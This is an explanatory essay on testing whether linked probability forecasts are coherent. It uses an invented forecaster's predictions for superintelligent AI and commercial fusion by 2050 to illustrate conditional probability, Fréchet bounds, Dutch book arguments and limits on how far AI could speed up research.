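# Checking whether expert forecasts of superintelligent AI, fusion power and other linked technologies are consistent with one another

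## Two forecasts that seem to clash

A consistency check on forecasts tests whether the probabilities someone has given for several events are compatible with one another. It is most useful for technologies that affect one another, because people usually forecast these separately. AI specialists estimate when machines will outdo human experts, and energy specialists estimate when fusion will run a power station. But a machine that outdid human experts would presumably outdo them at fusion research too, so a forecast about AI implies something about fusion, even if the forecaster hasn't considered it.

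In this invented example, a forecaster named Ruth gives a 70% chance of superintelligent AI by 2050, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. She gives a 5% chance of commercial fusion by 2050, meaning fusion plants that sell electricity to a grid as a business.

Many people find this pair odd. Designing a reactor is largely cognitive work, and so is predicting how plasma (the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion happens) will behave. Ruth thinks something much better at such work than any living physicist will probably exist by mid-century, yet she still thinks fusion will almost certainly miss the date. Officials already speak enthusiastically about the help far weaker AI can give. The World Economic Forum's *How AI will help get fusion from lab to grid by the 2030s* (2025) quotes the US energy secretary, Chris Wright: "It's hard to overstate the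 catalytic effect of artificial intelligence." Google DeepMind (2026) was more guarded. It considered whether AI models trained on data from JET, a large European fusion experiment, could speed up the work, and called it "possible, but challenging", partly because most of the data is raw and many of the insights are in scientists' logbooks.

### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and coherence

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 100% that measures how confident the forecaster is that an event will happen by a stated date. Ruth's 70% means that she would consider 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if superintelligent AI exists by 2050 and nothing if it doesn't.

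Ruth's two forecasts are unconditional, meaning that they don't assume any other event happens. She puts the probability of superintelligent AI by 2050, P(A), at 70% and the probability of commercial fusion by 2050, P(F), at 5%. A conditional forecast is the probability of one event assuming that another happens. For example, P(F|A), read as "the probability of F given A", is Ruth's probability of commercial fusion by 2050 in futures where superintelligent AI arrives by then. She has never stated it, but her two forecasts imply that it is at most about 7%. This makes it an implied conditional forecast, which is a conditional forecast that a person's other forecasts fix or bound.

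Some surveys collect conditional forecasts directly. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to predict better, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. In the summer of 2026, the organisers asked how many people would die of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 under different speeds of AI progress. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The gap between the two answers shows how much these experts think AI progress affects the outcome, which a single unconditional forecast of deaths in 2050 would not have shown.

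A set of forecasts is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. Small breaches are easy to find. Manifold is a site where users trade on questions with play money, and the price serves as the crowd's probability. An April 2025 copy of its market *Will we get AGI before we get fusion reactors?* also listed related markets, where traders put the chance of a fusion reactor at 71% before 2040 and 70% before 2041. Any reactor that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one, so the second probability shouldn't be lower. The one-point gap is incoherent, though it probably reflects thin trading more than muddled thinking. Ruth's two forecasts don't break the rules in this way, so any problem with them lies in what they imply.

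Coherence is different from accuracy, which is how close forecasts come to what actually happens. Someone who in 1900 gave powered flight by 1950 a 1% chance, and no powered flight by then a 99% chance, would have been coherent but badly wrong. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The powered flight forecast scores 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1.

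Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some city and a forecaster says "30%" every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are not much use, and her Brier score is 0.21. A colleague who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one is slightly miscalibrated, since her 90% events always happen, but her Brier score is better, at 0.01.

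Today we can check only whether Ruth's forecasts for 2050 are coherent, meaning that her numbers fit together. Scoring her accuracy will have to wait decades, and two forecasts are far too few to judge her calibration.

### What AI forecasters are predicting

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligent AI must meet a higher bar, so it can't be more likely than AGI by any given date. Writers often treat the two as the same thing. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* does this, for instance, when it compares company leaders' predictions about either one with an expert survey.

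The best recent numbers from a large panel are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June from answers collected in April and May. The exact event matters here. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. For this purpose AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

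- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance. The institute then asked what year it would happen, assuming it happens before 2100. The median expert answered 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

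The forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because the 50% chance by that year is conditional on something that itself has an 80% chance. The same multiplication gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person, but they are much more accurate than treating the year as an unconditional forecast.

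Ruth is therefore much more bullish than the median panelist. She gives a 70% chance of superintelligence by a date when the panel gives about a 40% chance of AGI. This gap is weak evidence against her, because the panel has a record of underestimating AI progress. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had mostly overestimated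 it, but only slightly.

Some specialists now expect very advanced AI far sooner than the panel does. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They also thought that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They were moved most by an estimate from METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Ruth's 70% by 2050 looks cautious next to these forecasts, although "better than top experts" is a somewhat lower bar than "far exceeds the best humans".

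Forecasts depend as much on definitions as on optimism. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance by 2060. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. If both questions had been about the same event, these answers would have been incoherent, because an event can't be less likely to happen by a later deadline. But the follow-up survey required cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. FutureSearch, which tracks how individual forecasters change their minds, instead requires that most purely cognitive labour can be automated at better quality, speed and cost than humans offer, though it includes some forecasters whose own definitions are only roughly the same.

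News reports sometimes misstate what kind of number a forecast is. Gizmodo reported that experts in an earlier LEAP survey gave a scenario of rapid AI progress a 23% chance. The survey had asked them what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick that scenario as the best match for events. An expert could be almost certain that 23% of the panel will pick the rapid scenario, yet give rapid progress itself a quite different probability. To check whether forecasts are consistent, we need to know whether each number is a probability and, if so, which event it refers to.

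### Four things "fusion" can mean

Forecasts about fusion suffer from a similar looseness. There are at least four milestones that a person might have in mind, and each is harder than the one before it:

1. **Fuel gain.** The fuel releases more energy than the machine put into it.
2. **Net electricity.** A whole plant generates more electricity than it uses to run itself.
3. **Commercial fusion.** Plants sell electricity to a grid as a business.
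4. **A large share of world energy.** Fusion supplies enough power to matter globally.

A fusion machine can achieve fuel gain and still be far from producing net electricity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine puts 10 units of heat into its fuel and the fuel releases 15, which is fuel gain. The heating equipment may have drawn 30 units of electricity to deliver those 10. If the plant captures all 25 units of heat and turns 40% of it into electricity, it makes 10 units after using 30. Gizmodo notes that scientists have already achieved ignition in laboratories, which in laser fusion means getting more energy from the fuel than the lasers delivered. Dan Yurman, who writes on nuclear energy, describes 53 firms as still racing to be the first to achieve net energy. These statements can both be true because "net energy" is used for both fuel gain and net electricity.

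"Fusion is unlikely by 2050" can therefore mean four different things. It is false if it refers to fuel gain. If it refers to net electricity, it is a bold forecast that goes against the plans of many engineers. Heatmap, a climate news outlet, reports that Helion aims to supply its first electricity to the grid as early as 2028 and that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is aiming for the 2030s. The British government's STEP plant should begin operating in the early 2040s, according to Google DeepMind. Fusion developers have missed many dates before, but a 5% forecast for net electricity implies a 95% chance that every project, including these three, will fail or slip past 2050.

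Ruth's 5% is for commercial fusion, which depends partly on whether the plants can make money. She could expect STEP to open on schedule and still doubt that anyone will run fusion plants as a business by 2050, because they would compete with solar panels and ordinary nuclear reactors for the same customers. Even a fusion enthusiast might think fusion is unlikely to supply a large share of world energy by 2050. Supplying a tenth of the electricity the world now generates would take about 400 one-gigawatt plants.

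Careful forecasters ask about the steps separately. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus asks *When will a fusion reactor reach the following energy gain (Q) milestones?*, where Q is the ratio of energy out to energy in.

### Whether anyone holds both views

Ruth's pair of answers would be more interesting if a survey had found many real people giving it, but no survey has yet turned up in which the same experts were asked about both superintelligent AI and commercial fusion. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the right kind of conditional question in the summer of 2026, but its published questions covered health, economic growth, the value of AI to its users and life satisfaction. In YouGov's *Emerging Technology* (2023), a poll of 1,000 Americans, 46% said that computers were already more intelligent than people or would be before 2050. The poll also covered AI and fifteen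 other technologies, including lab-grown meat and personal space travel, but not fusion. Smithsonian Magazine's *What Will America Look Like in 2050?* describes a poll in which most Americans expected computers that converse like people and an energy supply that comes mostly from sources other than oil, which could mean coal rather than fusion.

Forecasters have long divided technologies among different people. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes one of the first systematic attempts at long-range technological forecasting, carried out at the RAND Corporation. The study recruited six groups of experts and assigned scientific breakthroughs to one group and automation to another. Every participant received all six questionnaires, and some volunteered answers outside their own field, but the design did not depend on these extra answers.

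The Manifold market is the closest thing to a single crowd judging both technologies, and its users disagreed with Ruth. In April 2025 they gave a 56% chance that AGI would come before a fusion reactor able to run for 24 hours at engineering breakeven, the point where a plant makes as much electricity as it uses. In the related markets they gave a 90% chance of AGI before 2048 and a 70% chance of such a reactor before 2041, so they expected both. This is thin evidence, since different people may have traded in each market and the reactor would not have to make money.

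The apparent clash usually comes from pairing a high number from an AI forecaster with a low one from a fusion sceptic. Each person's own views may still be consistent, since the AI forecaster may expect plenty of fusion plants and the sceptic may think superintelligence is a century away.

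## What the rules of probability require of linked forecasts

We can check whether one person's forecasts are consistent without knowing anything about plasma or computer chips. The check takes only a few rules of probability, and most of the arithmetic is adding and multiplying. A still means that superintelligent AI arrives by 2050, and F means that commercial fusion does. "Not A" means that superintelligent AI doesn't arrive by then.

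### Opposites, narrower events and deadlines

The probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

Ruth gives superintelligent AI a 70% chance of arriving by 2050, so she must give a 30% chance to its not arriving by then. A forecaster who answers the two questions on different days, or in different words, may well give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. AI forecasters usually answer each question separately, and they often make this mistake. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for the probabilities of events and their opposites. The two probabilities typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%.

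Another rule concerns events that contain one another. If Y happens in every future where X happens, then X can't be more likely than Y:

P(X) ≤ P(Y)

Commercial fusion requires plants that generate net electricity, so Ruth must give net electricity by 2050 at least the 5% that she gives commercial fusion. Similarly, her 70% for superintelligent AI commits her to at least 70% for AGI. The rule is easy to break when the narrower event is described in plausible detail. "An AI designs a cheap reactor, and fusion plants are in business by 2050" adds a condition to "fusion plants are in business by 2050", so Ruth can't give it more than 5%, even though it may sound more believable.

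Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, illustrate the rule with football. Anyone who gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. They point out that if forecasts break the rule, at least one of them must be wrong, but the rule doesn't tell us which.

The rule for deadlines, which the Manifold traders narrowly broke, is a special case of this one:

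P(F by 2040) ≤ P(F by 2050)

The difference between the two is the probability that the event first happens between the deadlines. If Ruth gives commercial fusion 5% by 2050 and 20% by 2060, she gives it a 15% chance of arriving in the 2050s. The rule applies to whether something happens *by* a date, not to whether it is true *on* a date. Someone could coherently think fusion plants are more likely to be selling power in 2060 than in 2070, since the companies might go bankrupt in between. Sporting records can't get worse over time, but Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes forecast a worse record for a later year than for an earlier one.

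### What Ruth's pair of forecasts commits her to

These rules don't yet connect AI with fusion, because neither event contains the other. The limits on how often two such events can happen together are known as the Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. The probability of both can't exceed the probability of the less likely one. It also can't be lower than the amount by which their sum exceeds 1:

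max(0, P(A) + P(F) − 1) ≤ P(A and F) ≤ min(P(A), P(F))

The lower limit is less obvious than the upper one. The Manifold traders gave AGI a 90% chance before 2048 and a fusion reactor a 70% chance before 2041. That leaves a 10% chance of no AGI by its deadline and a 30% chance of no reactor by its deadline, so the chance that at least one is missing is at most 40%. The chance of getting both by their deadlines must therefore be at least 60%, even though nobody asked the traders about both together.

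Ruth's two probabilities sum to only 75%, so the lower limit is zero. The upper limit is 5%. To turn this into a forecast about fusion in futures with superintelligent AI, we divide by the probability of those futures:

P(F|A) = P(A and F) / P(A) ≤ 0.05 / 0.70 ≈ 7.1%

Ruth's two forecasts are coherent, but the 7% limit commits her to at least a 93% chance that commercial fusion will not arrive by 2050 even if superintelligent AI does. She may never have considered that claim, and she may reject it when she does. How defensible it is depends on what such an AI could do for fusion and how many years it would have before 2050.

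The limit leaves her more freedom than it seems to. Her 5% is an average over futures with and without superintelligent AI, so a higher chance in one group means a lower chance in the other. The table gives some combinations that fit her two forecasts.

| Her view of superintelligent AI | P(F given A) | P(F given not A) |
|---|---|---|
| It would rule out commercial fusion by 2050 | 0% | 16.7% |
| It would make no difference | 5% | 5% |
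| It would triple fusion's chances | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| It would multiply fusion's chances by ten | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| Fusion has no chance without it | 7.1% | 0% |

Ruth can therefore believe that superintelligent AI would help fusion enormously, but only if she also believes that fusion has almost no chance without it and would still be unlikely with it.

The ceiling on the probability of fusion given AI is P(F) divided by P(A), so it is low only when the forecast for AI is much higher than the forecast for fusion. The LEAP panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Someone who combined that with a 5% chance of commercial fusion could give fusion at most a 12.5% chance in futures with AGI. With the same fusion forecast and a 10% chance of superintelligent AI, the ceiling would be 50%, and with a 5% chance or less there would be no ceiling.

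### When stated conditional forecasts contradict the rest

Suppose we now ask Ruth directly. She thinks about it and gives commercial fusion a 40% chance if superintelligent AI arrives by 2050 and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Many people would find both answers reasonable. But conditional forecasts like these fix the unconditional one, through the law of total probability:

P(F) = P(F|A) × P(A) + P(F|not A) × P(not A)

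With Ruth's numbers, this is 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.28 + 0.015 = 0.295.

Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, Ruth's forecasts imply that superintelligent AI arrives in 700, and that 40% of those, or 280, also have commercial fusion. Of the 300 futures without superintelligent AI, 5%, or 15, have commercial fusion. That makes 295 futures with fusion, or 29.5%, but Ruth originally said 5%, which is 50 futures. Her four forecasts cannot all hold at once, so they are incoherent.

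As with the World Cup, the rules show how far apart her numbers are, but not which one is mistaken. Her 5% forecast for fusion equals her forecast for fusion without superintelligent AI, so it would fit her two conditional forecasts only if she gave superintelligent AI a 0% chance.

A quick version of this test doesn't need P(A). An unconditional forecast is a weighted average of the two conditional ones, so it must lie between them. If Ruth had given fusion a 40% chance with superintelligent AI and a 10% chance without it, her overall forecast of 5% would have been incoherent, whatever probability she gave superintelligent AI. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) includes the law of total probability among the ten rules it uses to test AI forecasters, along with the rules for opposites, narrower events and two events together.

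### Why checking pairs is not enough

Each problem so far involves forecasts about one or two events. A set of forecasts about three or more events can be incoherent even if every pair in it is coherent.

Suppose specialists in fusion, nuclear fission and solar power each give a 50% chance that their own technology will supply most of the world's electricity in 2100. "Most" means more than half, so at most one of the three technologies can do this, and the probabilities of events that exclude one another can't total more than 100%. Any two of the forecasts are consistent, because they sum to 100%, which is possible if the third technology has no chance. But all three sum to 150%, so together they are inconsistent.

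Each specialist may have applied the rules of probability correctly. The fusion specialist can coherently say 50%, provided she gives no more than 50% to everything else combined. But anyone who believes all three forecasts holds contradictory beliefs, as an energy ministry might after asking the leading expert in each field. This mistake is easy to make when forecasts come from separate panels, as they mostly did in Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study.

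Forecasts can also be jointly too low. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who thinks that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes. Each gene is found in 60% of patients with the disease. Any two of the genes could have those frequencies if the hypothesis were true. But if every patient had at least two of the genes, the three percentages would sum to at least 200%, and they sum to only 180%, so the hypothesis and the data can't both be right.

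### The general check

One method catches every inconsistency of this kind, however many events it involves. We list all the combinations of outcomes, cross out the impossible ones, and check whether we can assign a probability to each remaining combination so that the totals match the forecasts. The forecasts are coherent if and only if such an assignment exists.

Ruth's original pair gives four combinations. If t stands for the probability of getting both technologies, her forecasts determine the other three:

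| Combination | Probability |
|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI and commercial fusion | t |
| Superintelligent AI only | 0.70 − t |
| Commercial fusion only | 0.05 − t |
| Neither | 0.25 + t |

These always sum to 1, and none is negative as long as t is between 0 and 0.05. Many assignments therefore fit, and her pair is coherent. But her stated 40% for fusion given superintelligent AI would require t to be 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28, which would give "commercial fusion only" an impossible probability of −0.23.

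Each of the three technologies either supplies most of the electricity or doesn't, which gives eight combinations. Four of these are impossible because no two technologies can each supply more than half. The other four are fusion only, fission only, solar only and none of them. *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates* (2021) makes the same reduction from eight to four for Brazil, Spain and France winning the World Cup. The three specialists' forecasts put 50% on each of the first three combinations, which leaves an impossible −50% for "none of them".

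For larger sets, a computer can do the search by linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and limits, meaning ones that only add the unknowns or multiply them by constants. Conditional forecasts fit this form too, because "P(F|A) is 40%" can be rewritten as "P(A and F) is 0.40 times P(A)". Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig warn in *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments* that this translation can fail when the condition might have zero probability. If P(A) is zero, the equation reads 0 = 0 and holds whatever the conditional forecast was. Someone certain that superintelligent AI won't arrive could then give fusion both a 40% and a 90% chance if the AI did arrive, and the simple check would not detect the contradiction. The paper's method handles such cases.

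Linear programming can also find the lowest and highest probability that a coherent set of forecasts allows for a new event. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that any probability between those limits is also allowed, and called the result the fundamental theorem of probability. Even detailed forecasts can leave a wide range. In an example from Walley and colleagues, someone gives an exact probability to each of the 27 possible combinations of results in a three-match football tournament. The probability that a particular team wins the tournament could still be anything from 32.5% to 53%, because goals decide ties and the forecasts don't cover goals. *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, by Lad, Dickey and Rahman, extends the method to forecasts given as ranges or rankings, such as "fission is more likely than fusion", instead of exact numbers.

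The difficulty is the length of the list. Each new event doubles it, so n events give 2ⁿ combinations:

- 3 events give 8.
- 10 events give 1,024.
- 20 events give about a million.
- 30 events give about a billion.

Logical links between events can greatly reduce the number of possible combinations of outcomes. Ten deadlines for the same invention leave only 11 combinations, because an invention that meets one deadline also meets every later one. But loosely related events, such as progress in AI, fusion, batteries and gene therapy, allow nearly every combination.

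Finger explains that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to verify but nobody has found a way to solve the problem that is quick in every case. If a set of k forecasts is coherent, however, some assignment fits it while giving nonzero probability to at most k + 1 combinations. For 30 forecasts about 30 events, that is at most 31 combinations out of about a billion. Practical programs therefore start with a few combinations and add others only when they would help.

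### The Dutch book argument

Ruth might accept this arithmetic and still ask why she should care. The best-known answer is the Dutch book argument, made by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 and by de Finetti soon afterwards. A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall, although the person who accepts them considers each one fair.

Someone who held all three specialists' forecasts could accept a set of bets that was certain to lose money. She would consider 50 cents a fair price for a one-dollar ticket on each technology, so she could spend $1.50 on all three tickets and get back at most $1.

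Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out the reasoning in four premises, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. Your probabilities match the prices at which you would buy or sell bets.
2. If those prices break the rules of probability, there is a set of bets at those prices that loses you money whatever happens.
3. If there is such a set of bets, you are open to a sure loss.
4. If you are open to a sure loss in this way, you are irrational.

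It follows that anyone whose probabilities break the rules is irrational.

The second premise is a mathematical theorem, and Ruth's contradictory forecasts show how it works. Suppose a bookmaker offers her three bets:

- **Fusion, given superintelligent AI.** Ruth pays $40. If superintelligent AI arrives by 2050, she gets $100 if commercial fusion does too and nothing otherwise. If the AI doesn't arrive, she gets her $40 back. This is fair by her 40% conditional forecast.
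- **Superintelligent AI.** Ruth pays $28 and gets $40 if superintelligent AI arrives. This is fair by her 70%.
- **Fusion.** The bookmaker pays Ruth $5, and she pays him $100 if commercial fusion arrives. This is fair by her 5%.

Her winnings and losses in each possible future are as follows:

| What happens by 2050 | Fusion given AI | AI | Fusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +$60 | +$12 | −$95 | −$23 |
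| Superintelligent AI only | −$40 | +$12 | +$5 | −$23 |
| Commercial fusion only | $0 | −$28 | −$95 | −$123 |
| Neither | $0 | −$28 | +$5 | −$23 |

Ruth loses at least $23 in every case. Her first two bets together amount to paying $28 for a ticket that returns $100 if both technologies arrive. She then sold, for $5, a ticket that pays $100 if fusion arrives, with or without AI. She paid more for the narrower claim than she charged for the wider one. The bookmaker can work out these profitable bets from her forecasts alone, without knowing anything about fusion.

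Hájek points out that the Dutch book argument also needs a converse. If coherent people were open to sure losses too, there would be no reason to prefer coherence. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman separately proved in 1955 that no set of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss. A bookmaker therefore can't guarantee a profit from Ruth's original forecasts of 70% for superintelligent AI and 5% for commercial fusion, so the Dutch book argument can't show that they are unreasonable, even if they are.

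### Objections to the argument

One objection is that Ruth may never meet a bookmaker who wants to exploit her, and she can refuse to bet if she does. Another is that a bookmaker who took the other side of all three bets would give her a sure gain of at least $23. The chance of a sure gain seems as good a reason to be incoherent as the risk of a sure loss is to be coherent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* outlines Hájek's reply to the point about gains. A sensible person accepts bets she thinks are better than fair, as well as bets she thinks are exactly fair. Coherent people who bet this way can also make sure gains if someone offers them generous enough prices, but only incoherent people can be certain to lose on bets they consider fair or better.

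The objection that a forecaster can refuse to bet needs a different reply, which many philosophers trace to Ramsey. On this view, the bets only expose a fault that is already in the forecasts. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone who broke the rules would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". Ruth sells a promise of $100 if fusion arrives for $5, yet she will pay $28 for two promises that together are worth no more than that one, and often less. Refusing to bet protects her savings, but she still has two incompatible views about how likely fusion is. If she advised a government on energy, its policy could depend on which question it asked her.

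I think this is the right way to read the argument, but it still relies on the first premise's link between probabilities and prices, which is unreliable for events this large. If superintelligent AI made everyone rich, an extra dollar might mean little to Ruth in exactly the futures where her AI ticket paid out. She could then refuse to pay 70 cents for the ticket and still be 70% confident that it will pay out. Conditional bets raise a separate problem, which Hájek illustrates by adapting an example about being spied on by the CIA. Suppose you think that if the CIA is spying on you, you will probably never know. A bet that you will know, conditional on the CIA spying on you, is still worth a lot, because you win it as soon as you learn that the bet is on.

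The third premise, that a bundle of bets is worth the sum of its parts, has a similar gap. The encyclopedia's example is a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to make both, since losing both would leave him without the fare. A common response is to imagine bets that pay in whatever the person ultimately values, so that each unit is worth the same to her however many she has. This removes the problem with the bus fare but makes the argument more abstract. According to the encyclopedia, with idealised assumptions like these, the argument establishes that incoherence is a defect in how a person evaluates her options, but not that every incoherent person is being unreasonable.

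A more practical objection is that nobody can be fully coherent over many events. Strictly, the rules require certainty about every logical truth, so someone who gives Fermat's Last Theorem a 90% chance of being true, having never heard that it was proved, is incoherent. Thirty yes-or-no events also have about a billion possible combinations, and no one can check them all before making a forecast. If full coherence is impossible, it seems harsh to call people irrational for lacking it.

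Hájek accepts that the standard is an ideal, meant for a reasoner who sees every logical consequence of her beliefs. Defenders usually add that people can come closer to the ideal and that doing so is worthwhile, partly because incoherent forecasts give up accuracy for no benefit. Paleka and colleagues measure incoherence by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. By their measure, giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite is about a hundred times worse than giving 50% and 51%, and they count a set of forecasts as failing only if it is at least as bad as the 50% and 60% case. Babic doubts that comparing degrees of incoherence shows who is more rational, and argues that such comparisons depend too much on luck.

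The objection is weak for a small set of forecasts. Ruth gave four numbers about two events, and she could have found the contradiction with a pocket calculator. Her other answers imply 29.5% where she gave 5%, a gap far too large to come from rounding.

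## Why advanced AI could speed up other technologies, and what limits the effect

On reflection, Ruth gave commercial fusion a 40% chance by 2050 if superintelligent AI arrives and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The rules of probability allow any gap between those two numbers. Whether a gap this large is reasonable depends on what the AI would do for fusion and how long that would take.

### Three kinds of link between technologies

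One technology can help people produce another. For example, an AI that designed better magnets would help people build fusion plants sooner, so fusion should be more likely in futures with that AI than in futures without it. Most people who find Ruth's original forecasts odd have this link in mind.

Two technologies can also depend on the same cause. Economic growth helps fund both data centres and experimental reactors, and a long depression would probably delay both. Suppose Ruth thinks the years to 2050 are equally likely to be prosperous or stagnant. In prosperous futures she gives superintelligent AI a 90% chance and fusion a 9% chance, and in stagnant ones she gives them 50% and 1%. These average to her original 70% and 5%. Suppose she also thinks AI would not help fusion engineers, so its arrival doesn't change the chance of fusion within either kind of future. Fusion still has a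 6.1% chance in futures with superintelligent AI and only a 2.3% chance in futures without it, because both technologies are more likely in prosperous futures.

Technologies can also compete. An investor who puts a billion dollars into data centres can't also put it into a reactor. If AI made solar panels and batteries extremely cheap, fewer electricity companies would want fusion plants. This competition lowers P(F|A).

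A conditional forecast combines all of this into one number. Someone who gives fusion a 6% chance with AI and 2% without it might think that AI triples fusion's chances, or that AI has no effect and a common cause explains the difference. But a common cause is unlikely to explain a jump as large as Ruth's, from 5% to 40%, so she has to believe that AI would greatly help people build fusion plants.

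### More researchers and more ideas

Advanced AI could greatly speed up other technologies by making researchers less scarce. Raising and training a physicist takes more than twenty years. Once an AI system can do a physicist's work, its owner can create more such systems by copying the software onto more chips, and each copy may work much faster than a person.

Economists describe what extra research effort buys with an idea production function. A common version, based on work by the economist Charles Jones in the 1990s, is:

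g = c × Rᵃ / Tᵇ

Here g is the growth rate of technology, R is the amount of research effort, T is the level that technology has already reached, and c is a constant. The other two letters stand for two kinds of diminishing returns:

- The exponent a is usually between 0 and 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If a is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
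- The exponent b is above 0 if ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If b is 1, progress runs at half the speed once technology is twice as advanced, unless research effort grows to compensate.

The second effect can be large. According to the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

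In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could more than offset these diminishing returns. They think AI that can meaningfully substitute for human researchers could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

The formula shows how much research this would take. Suppose that a is 0.5 and b is 1, and that technology would normally become four times as advanced over a century, or grow about 1.4% a year. To fit that century of progress into a decade, technology has to advance ten times as fast. Research effort must therefore rise 100-fold at the start, because the square root of 100 is 10. By the end of the decade technology is four times as advanced, so the same effort would produce progress at a quarter of the speed. Making up for that takes another 16-fold increase, to 1,600 times the original effort.

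No country could train that many scientists, but supplying the equivalent with AI is less far-fetched. A field with 1,000 researchers would need the equivalent of 1.6 million, which could be 160,000 AI copies that each match a human researcher and work ten times as fast. The effort required depends heavily on the exponents, though. If a is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the same decade needs about 2.6 million times the original effort. Economists can't measure these exponents precisely, and no one has observed a field whose research effort rose a thousandfold in ten years.

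Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reached a similar figure for one field. In a 2024 essay he predicted that AI would compress the progress human biologists would have made over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years. He assumed millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, so a tenfold speed-up is modest by comparison. He kept it modest because he expected several things to hold the AI back:

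- The outside world has its own pace. Cells and animals grow only so fast, and so do experiments on them.
- Some questions lack data, and more thinking doesn't replace it.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very intelligent AI could not predict them well.
- People impose limits, such as laws on clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits.
- The laws of physics rule some things out.

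Amodei expected AI to get around most of these limits over time, for example by inventing better experiments, though not the laws of physics. His tenfold figure is a judgement about how these pressures balance, not a calculation from a formula like the one above.

### Why the slowest steps set the pace

In the idea production function, progress depends only on research effort. Real projects also need workshops, test sites, raw materials and permission, which more thinking does not automatically supply.

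Amdahl's law describes what happens when only part of a job gets faster. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about programs that run on many processors at once. If a share q of the original time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − q) + q/s)

A hypothetical 25-year programme to develop a new kind of power plant has 8 years of analysis and design followed by 17 years of building and testing. If AI makes the analysis and design 100 times faster, those 8 years shrink to about a month, but the programme still takes about 17 years. Here q is 0.32 and s is 100, so the overall speed-up is 1.46. An infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 1.47.

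The AI's intelligence may therefore matter less than people expect. Once thinking takes up a negligible part of the schedule, a more intelligent AI speeds up the project only if it also shortens the other 17 years.

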